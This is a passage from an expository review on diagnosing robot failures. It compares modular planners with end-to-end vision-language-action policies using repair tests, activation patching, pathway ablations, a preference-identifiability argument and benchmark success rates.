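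These grasp proposals are a readable intermediate output. If none of them is on the lemonade can, the vision factor is at fault. If a good grasp on the can has a low probability, the language component is the first thing to check. If the robot chooses that grasp and the can slips, the error lies in the grasp or its execution. As a repair test on the choice of object, an engineer could select the lemonade's grasp by hand and let the system continue.

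A low probability is still ambiguous in the same way as SayCan's language score, because the component may have misread "lemonade" or mistaken the can for a cola. A strong prior can also outweigh a correct reading. If the priors are 0.7 for the cola and 0.3 for the lemonade, and the language likelihoods are 0.35 and 0.65, the products are 0.245 and 0.195. The cola scores higher even though the language factor favours the lemonade, and changing either factor would correct the choice.

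Once the robot is holding something, BayesVLA generates a continuous movement, with no list of proposals to inspect. If the robot puts the can in the wrong place, the error is about as hard to trace as with an ordinary VLA. Xu and colleagues report that BayesVLA generalises better than existing methods to new instructions, objects and surroundings, both in simulation and on real robots.

### Decoding a target and showing that it drives the arm

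An engineer who can't change how a network was trained can still examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Decoding means training a classifier to predict something from these activations, as Jiang and colleagues did with the requested object. This can show that the activations contain the information, but the engineer has to change that information and see the arm move differently to show that it drives the movement.

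Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, did this by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. In one run, an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction names the apple. In the other, the objects have changed places and the instruction names the banana, so the target is on the left both times. The researchers copy some of the second run's activations into the first. The arm should now go right, where the banana is in the first scene, if the copied signal means "banana", but still go left if it means "left".

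They measured the effect as a fraction of the way to the other object's path:

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_orig, τ_ref − τ_orig⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_orig‖²

τ_orig is the predicted path without patching, τ_patch is the path with it, and τ_ref is the path the policy predicts in the original scene when the instruction names the other object. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in that direction and 1 if it moves the path all the way.

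In the early layers, copying the noun from one run to another changed which object the policy chose, and copying the image tokens changed where it located the object. In later layers, the text tokens carried the target's location. In π0.5, the image tokens carried it too, because they can draw on the instruction. The action component received this information through a narrow band of layers, and by then it specified a place and no longer a type of object. When the two runs had different target locations, replacing what the action component received from three adjacent layers of π0.5 moved the path more than 70% of the way to the other run's path. When the target was on the same side in both runs, the shift was at most about 2%.

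This allows a kind of repair test inside an end-to-end policy. After a wrong reach, an engineer could copy in the location signal from a run where the policy correctly targeted the lemonade. If the arm then went to the lemonade, the fault arose before the action component received the location. Patching only the noun or only the early image tokens might then help the engineer tell a misread word from a misidentified can.

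However, the method needs a run in which the policy responds to the instruction. If the policy goes to the cola whatever the instruction, τ_ref equals τ_orig, the denominator is zero and E is undefined. The measurements also cover only the first moment of each episode, with 13 pairs of objects and two locations. Another experiment supports the importance of the narrow band over whole tasks. Swann and colleagues trained a version of another VLA, MolmoBot, with only three of the 36 connections to its action component. It averaged 46.7% success, against 46.9% for the original. Fine-tuned versions with a single connection averaged 44.5% when that connection was inside the band and 17.8% when it was outside.

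### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Blocking a connection is another way to test causal use. In π0.5, the action tokens can get information from the instruction directly or through image tokens that have already drawn on it. Shi and colleagues blocked these connections in LIBERO's original scenes and measured the success rate in percent.

| Blocked in π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
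|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Exchange between image and text tokens | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Action tokens' access to text | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Both | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |

In the Goal suite, where the policy needs the instruction, blocking direct access to the text made no difference, but blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success to roughly chance. The instruction evidently selects the task through the image tokens.

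Results on the Long suite show why such cuts must be interpreted carefully. Blocking the exchange reduced success to zero, but blocking direct access as well raised it to 71.5%. A second cut can't restore missing information, so the first must have left the network with a harmful combination of signals. The 39.0% for blocking direct access alone is also misleading. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the instruction's tokens, average success fell by 1.3 points, compared with 13.8 points over the four suites when they blocked all text tokens. Most of the loss in success on Long therefore seems to come from blocking marker tokens that contain no words.

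The original scenes also don't show what the direct route does, because each object is where it was in training. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object, put another in its place, and ran π0.5 for 200 episodes under each condition.

| Blocked in π0.5 | Reached the moved object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 15 |
| Image tokens' access to the instruction | 0 | 5 |
| Action tokens' access to the instruction | 64 | 81 |
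| Both | 4 | 8 |

(The count of reaches leaves out two of the five tasks, where the object stood at another target's training place and the policy might have gone there out of habit. This is why completed tasks can outnumber reaches.)

The instruction directed the arm to the object's current position through the image tokens, but it also had a direct effect that drew the arm to the object's old position. Zhang and colleagues call this direct effect an instruction shortcut, in which the words send the arm to a familiar place or trigger a familiar movement, whatever the camera shows. When the objects were back in their original places, both routes led to the same spot, so π0.5 still reached them in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route.

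A cut might improve reaching for an unrelated reason, so the researchers also sent a different instruction along the direct route. In a task with orange juice, the image tokens received the correct instruction while the action tokens received one for a second object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed where the second object used to be, which it never did with the correct instruction. When the image tokens received no instruction, it closed there in all 50. This is stronger evidence that the direct route carries information about a place, although the researchers ran this test on only two tasks.

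The results also help show whether a policy lost the instruction or outweighed it. π0 nearly always went to the old place too, so an observer would have seen the same mistake, but neither cut alone made π0 produce a counted reach to the moved object. Attention from the object's name to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 and below average in π0. π0.5 had apparently located the object and then overridden that information. π0 seems not to have located it by name at all, which looks more like a knowledge error.

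### Supplying the right place

Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a correction, Pathway-Separated Guidance. It measures how much each route changes the predicted movement v, then strengthens one effect and removes the other:

v_new = v + 5 × v_image − v_direct

With relocated objects in the Object suite, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Correct reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50. Results for the barbecue sauce didn't improve, and its name also drew little attention to it in the image. The gain was smaller when the researchers changed the request instead of moving the object, with correct reaches rising from 44.6% to 50.4%.

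Guidance of this kind amplifies the network's own estimate of the target, which may be wrong. To come closer to a repair test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image effect with a push towards the object's true position. With objects more than 30 cm from their training positions, the arm reached the object in 81% of episodes, up from 24% with the unmodified policy, but task success rose only from 6% to 18%. Most episodes still failed after the arm had reached the object, so aiming at the wrong place was not the only problem. The push may also have disturbed some later movements.

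Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, a separate group, supply the place without opening the network. They split success at each stage of a task into two parts:

Pr(success) = Pr(reaches the right object) × Pr(success | reaches the right object)

ReGuide uses a separate perception module to find the object named in the instruction. When the policy seems to be heading for something else, ReGuide moves the arm near the right object, to a position similar to those in the training demonstrations, then hands control back to the unchanged policy. On tasks that recombined familiar objects, destinations and scenes or introduced unseen objects, π0.5 alone averaged 39.0% success, compared with 94.0% on the original tasks. With ReGuide, the tested policies succeeded more often. The largest gain was 56.8 percentage points in the simulated tests and 75.0 points with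 a real arm.

If the policy picks up the lemonade after this help, it had the necessary skill and its earlier failure came from going to the wrong place. But ReGuide also corrects the gripper's angle, limits some of the policy's later movements and sometimes completes the release of an object, so a success with all of this help is weaker evidence of the policy's own skill than a success after the hand-back alone. Because the perception module chooses the can, the result can't show whether the policy had misread "lemonade" or mistaken the cola for it.

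## Which errors each design can tell apart

Modular systems also have some errors that can't be told apart, though not always the same ones as VLAs. Each cell of the table lists, in order, the quantity an observer can read for that kind of error, whether a tester could replace that quantity without changing anything else, and whether researchers have reported replacing it with a correct one.

| System | Goal error | Knowledge error | Capability error |
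|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Language score, mixed with facts about objects; not alone; no | Affordance value, mixed with the arm's ability; not alone; only the whole value, in a text simulator | The same affordance value; not alone; no |
| Inner Monologue | As in SayCan | Object list; yes; yes, by a person | Success report; yes; no |
| Code as Policies and CaP-X | Stored object names; yes; only whole programs | Stored positions; yes; yes, with true positions | Whatever the movement functions return; in part; no |
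| Embodied Agent Interface | Formal goal; yes; yes, with the annotated goal | Written rules for actions; yes; no | None, because valid actions always work |
| Planner with a VLA as its skill | Instruction to the VLA; yes; no, only planning aids | Estimated positions; yes; no, only better estimates | None |
| VLA that writes its reasoning | Object names in the text; yes; only along with positions and next steps | Positions in the text; yes; only along with object names | None |
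| VLA with no readable step | None, but some internal signals; in part; yes, in a few test scenes | None, but some internal signals; in part; yes, with the true position | None |

Most of the modular designs have a readable goal or target, but the only reported repair that corrected the goal alone is in Embodied Agent Interface, where simulated actions never fail. Repairs to the robot's knowledge are more common, probably because a simulator stores every object's true position, whereas a person has to supply the correct goal. The capability column has the fewest entries. Researchers mostly infer capability errors by correcting the target or the object positions and attributing any remaining failures to movement. This overcounts capability errors when the correction leaves another fault in place.

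### Three premises about goals

The argument that only modular stacks let an observer trace goal errors has three premises:

1. To attribute a failure to the goal, an observer needs a representation of the goal that can vary while everything else stays the same.
2. Modular stacks have such a representation.
3. End-to-end policies do not.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, changed nothing inside the agent, and concluded that it had learned the wrong goal. This seems to refute the first premise, but their conclusion depended on an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour alone cannot establish such an assumption.

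They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a function p, which turns any reward function into a policy. They call p a "planner", but it includes all of the agent's biases and false beliefs, not just a component that writes steps. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair with p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, such a p exists, because p can ignore the reward and always return π.

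Suppose a robot always brings lemonade when it could have brought cola. At least four descriptions fit.

| Value of lemonade | Value of cola | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest value |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest value |
| 0 | 1 | Aims for the drink with the highest value, but mistakes each drink for the other |
| 0 | 0 | Takes lemonade whatever the values are |

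The first robot is a perfect maximizer of R and the second is a perfect minimizer of −R. They act alike in every situation, because reversing both the values and the way of choosing leaves the behavior unchanged. In symbols, if −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, so more trials can't separate the two.

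The third robot has the right goal but makes a knowledge error. Putting the lemonade in a glass bottle would rule out confusion between similar cans, but the robot might still confuse the two drinks in any container.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the minimizer is about as simple as the maximizer. The fourth description is close to the simplest possible, since it requires little more than the policy itself. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person's wishes and biases would be more complex than these degenerate ones, but they present this as a conjecture. They write about human preferences,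 but the algebra applies equally to a robot's policy.

### Assumptions and access to internals

One reply is to assume something about how the agent chooses, commonly that it is noisily rational, which means it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. This rules out the minimizer. However, it misleads the observer when an agent makes the same mistake every time, because the mistake then looks like a preference. The observer would conclude, for example, that the third robot wanted lemonade.

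Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. For CoinRun, we can make the modest assumption that an agent that avoids obstacles all the way to the end of the level can still move well. This makes "it wants the coin but can't get there" a poor explanation, though it doesn't rule out an agent that wants the coin and fails to recognise it.

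Another reply is to look inside the agent. The theorem applies to an observer who knows only the behaviour, and two programs that behave alike can have different parts. Someone reading the lemonade robot's code could see whether it picks the highest or the lowest value. They could also raise the value the code assigns to cola and check whether the robot switches drinks. In a neural network, nobody has labelled the parts, so the observer also has to justify treating a particular signal as the goal.

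So the first premise is too strong. An observer can attribute a failure to an agent's goal without varying a goal representation, but only by making assumptions about the agent's competence and beliefs that its behaviour can't confirm.

### A written goal and the model that writes it

The modular robot in *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which is built from existing models, comes close to satisfying the second premise. It takes one pair of images of the table. One group of models estimates depth and proposes grasps, while a vision-language model labels the objects and writes a goal such as On(crackers, tray). A search program then looks for a sequence of picks and places that makes the goal true without collisions, and the robot carries out the whole sequence without taking another image.

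The search program plans only for the written goal. It may first move a can that blocks the crackers, but only if the goal can't be reached otherwise. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the engineers know the planner p because they chose the search method, and they can read the reward R in the log. A tester could change the goal to On(can, tray), leave the images, shapes and grasps as they were, and check that the arm moves the can.

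This shows what the search program was pursuing, but not why the vision-language model wrote that goal. If someone asks for peanut butter crackers and the goal names a packet of cheese crackers, the model may have misread the request or misidentified the packet. The model produces both the labels and the goal in a single query, so an observer can't easily tell these errors apart.

Shen and colleagues traced 55 failures in 173 trials to grasping (31), inaccurate object shapes (13), the vision-language model (6) and the search program (5). They describe the six vision-language errors as missed objects or wrong outlines, which are knowledge errors. Their breakdown has no category for a wrong goal, and they based it on tracing each run back to a module, not on repair tests.

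In SayCan and Code as Policies, the language model does the planning, but the plan it writes is not the same as its objective. SayCan's language score reflects both the goal and facts about objects, and a Code as Policies program contains its target but not the reason for choosing it. The goal the model outputs when asked may also differ from the one it uses to plan.

Suppose training has given a language-model planner a lasting preference for one brand of lemonade. When someone asks for "a drink", it writes "find the lemonade", "pick up the lemonade" and "bring it to the user". Every step is readable and suits the request, so there is no failure to explain. If someone asks for cola and the planner writes the same steps, the log shows that the planner chose lemonade, but not whether it prefers lemonade or misread the request. To find the preference, a tester would have to vary the requests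 and the available drinks many times, much as with an end-to-end policy.

The interface still rules out some explanations. If the planner receives only a correct list of objects that includes the cola, it can't have mistaken one can for another. If the next module receives only the words "pick up the lemonade", it can't have chosen a can based on its own reading of the user's request. Knowing what information reaches each module restricts what p could be, as the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for are also meant to do. The second premise is therefore true of the target that one module passes to another, but not of the language model's own objective.

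### Supplying a target to an end-to-end policy

The third premise is true of what an ordinary user can read in a vision-language-action model (VLA), but testers have changed the targets of a few VLAs by editing their internal signals. Supplying the target from outside the model is often easier.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMind*, tested π0.5 on simulated tasks such as picking the second block from the left when the blocks look alike. They then kept the model and scenes the same, but named the target explicitly and added a visual cue. Success rose from 11.3% to 39.2%, so trouble identifying the target contributed to many of the failures. Most attempts still failed, although a scripted controller given the correct targets completed 99.3% of the basic tasks. Some of the remaining failures were probably capability errors, but π0.5 had no training on these tasks and may not have used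 the cue. Because the test changed both the words and the image, it can't show whether π0.5 had misunderstood "second from the left" or miscounted the blocks.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, trained a VLA to use a dot that marks the target in a camera image. In 700 simulated episodes, they kept scene layouts from training but asked for a different target. The "soft" success rate, which counts some unfinished episodes where the robot was approaching the right target, was 16.1% for an ordinary version of the VLA and 38.0% for the version with correct dots. Even with correct dots, the robot still committed to a wrong target in a large share of episodes, 43.9%, down from 70.0% for the ordinary version.

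The two networks in this comparison were trained separately, so training may account for part of the difference. A cleaner repair test used one network and changed only the source of the dots. On unseen layouts, soft success was 48.8% when a vision-language model placed the dots and 60.3% when the simulator placed them correctly. About 11 of every 100 episodes therefore depended on the vision-language model's choice of target. A wrong dot is easy to replace, but it doesn't show whether the model misread the request or misjudged the scene.

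Chen and colleagues also separated two problems by changing the training data. In one task, the robot had to reach for one of two books, and the requested book had always been on the same side in training. They extended each demonstration to begin equally far from both books. After training on these, the robot committed to the wrong book in 43.5% of episodes when the request changed, down from 79.7%, but its completion rate stayed at 10.1%. The original demonstrations evidently caused many of the wrong choices, but something else, probably the movement, kept the robot from finishing.

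### Success rates on the same tasks

Readable steps would be less useful if they made robots fail much more often. Several recent studies compare the two designs' success rates, in percent, on the same tasks.

| Tasks | Modular or code-writing system | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 28 tabletop scenes | 59.4 | 33.3 |
| Shen and colleagues, nine tasks from the MolmoSpaces benchmark | 46.1 | 13.6 to 41.3, or 60.1 with training in the same simulator |
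| Fu and colleagues, LIBERO-PRO with objects moved | 20 | 25 |
| Fu and colleagues, LIBERO-PRO with the instruction changed | 16 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, unseen household layouts, completed tasks only | 5.1 to 51.4 | 27.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, GeoMind's basic tasks | 4.0 to 16.9 | 11.3 to 26.4 |

In the tabletop scenes, TiPToP's advantage over π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations, came from the harder tasks. TiPToP completed 23 of 40 multi-step trials to π0.5-DROID's six, but π0.5-DROID led by 27 to 22 on simple pick-and-place tasks. In the eight scenes that TiPToP's developers ran, TiPToP led by 28 to 9 out of 40. Its lead was smaller but still clear in the 15 real-robot scenes that an outside team ran, at 42 to 27 out of 75.

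The LIBERO-PRO results fit earlier evidence that VLAs cope better with small scene changes than with new requests. The code-writing system, CaP-Agent0, had no training on these tasks and did about equally well under both kinds of change. But its lead on changed instructions is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured a much higher success rate for π0.5 on such tests.

Chen and colleagues' results depend mainly on which language model writes the programs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 51.4% of the tasks, while the small model Qwen3.5-4B completed 5.1%. The VLA, built on the same small model, completed 27.9%. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the VLA learned from demonstrations while each code writer developed its program over ten practice episodes per task. Still, it suggests that a readable program improves performance only if a strong enough model writes it.

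GeoMind found that the two modular systems it tested, COPA and MOKA, did worse overall. Both use a vision-language model to decide where to act and then carry out a scripted movement. If the model locates an object wrongly, the error carries over into the plan and the movement.

Each of these comparisons changes more than the robot's structure. *VABench* (2026), a benchmark of robot control by vision-language models, notes that a fair test of separating planning from control would need a common VLA controller, an explicit instruction interface and matched training. The results in the table show that a modular robot can compete with a VLA, but not how much the interfaces themselves reduce performance.

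### Information lost at the interface

TiPToP's failures with bananas show that drawback more directly. By default, its perception module passes each object to the planner as a convex hull, a simplified shape with every hollow filled in. This saves time, but the planner then treats the space inside a banana's curve as solid. In one simulated scene, the robot had to put a banana in a bin. TiPToP failed all ten trials, while π0.5-DROID, which uses the camera images directly, succeeded in nine.

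TiPToP takes no new images after it starts moving, so it can't retry a slipped grasp. In a scene with red cubes, it succeeded in one of five trials, while π0.5-DROID succeeded every time. Engineers can fix both this weakness and the problem of incomplete object shapes while keeping the modules. TiPToP can use a model that reconstructs full shapes, which adds about ten seconds per object, and Shen and colleagues propose repeating perception and planning after each pick and place.

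Even with better modules, the more general objection remains that separately trained modules don't learn what the others need. *ImaginationPolicy* (2025) argues that an end-to-end policy can benefit from joint optimization, in which training adjusts the whole path from image to movement together. For example, a detector that locates a mug to within 1 cm may be accurate enough for its own training objective, but a 1 cm error at the handle can ruin a grasp. With joint training, the failed grasp would also correct the part of the network that located the handle. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) adds that modular pipelines increase planning delays and engineering work, and lack a unified way to fine-tune the underlying model for continuous movement.

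Information can also get lost between the parts of a VLA. Most VLAs first compress the image with a visual encoder, and *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) argues that this weakens details that movements depend on, such as edges, depth and small changes in an object's state. In its controlled comparisons, a VLA without a separate encoder performed better, and the signals most useful for action often peaked well before the final visual representation. These comparisons don't directly test the interface between a planner and a skill, but a label such as "mug" loses far more of this detail than a learned visual representation does.

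Replacing a weak module doesn't always improve the robot's performance. *PLanAR* (2026) tested the modules of a robot system separately and then assigned different vision-language models to different modules. The combination did not consistently beat a single strong model. In the kitchen tests, one replacement confused the middle drawer with the top one and made the system worse. The modular design made models easy to swap, but a module's score on its own test did not reliably predict how the whole robot would perform.

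An engineer can avoid some of the loss by adding a readable target and keeping the camera images, as Chen and colleagues did with their dots. They also tested a version that showed the same target as a separate heat map, without the surrounding scene. The two versions had similar soft success on unseen layouts, but the dot version completed more tasks (44.8% against 39.0%), possibly because its image also showed the surroundings.

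However, failures are harder to trace when the VLA keeps its other inputs alongside the dots. TiPToP's search program doesn't receive the user's request, so if the robot puts the wrong packet on the tray, an observer can check the written goal first. The VLA with dots still receives the full instruction and the unmarked images, and can act on those instead. If the dot is on the lemonade and the robot takes the cola, the dot shows which drink it should have taken, but not which one it was aiming for.
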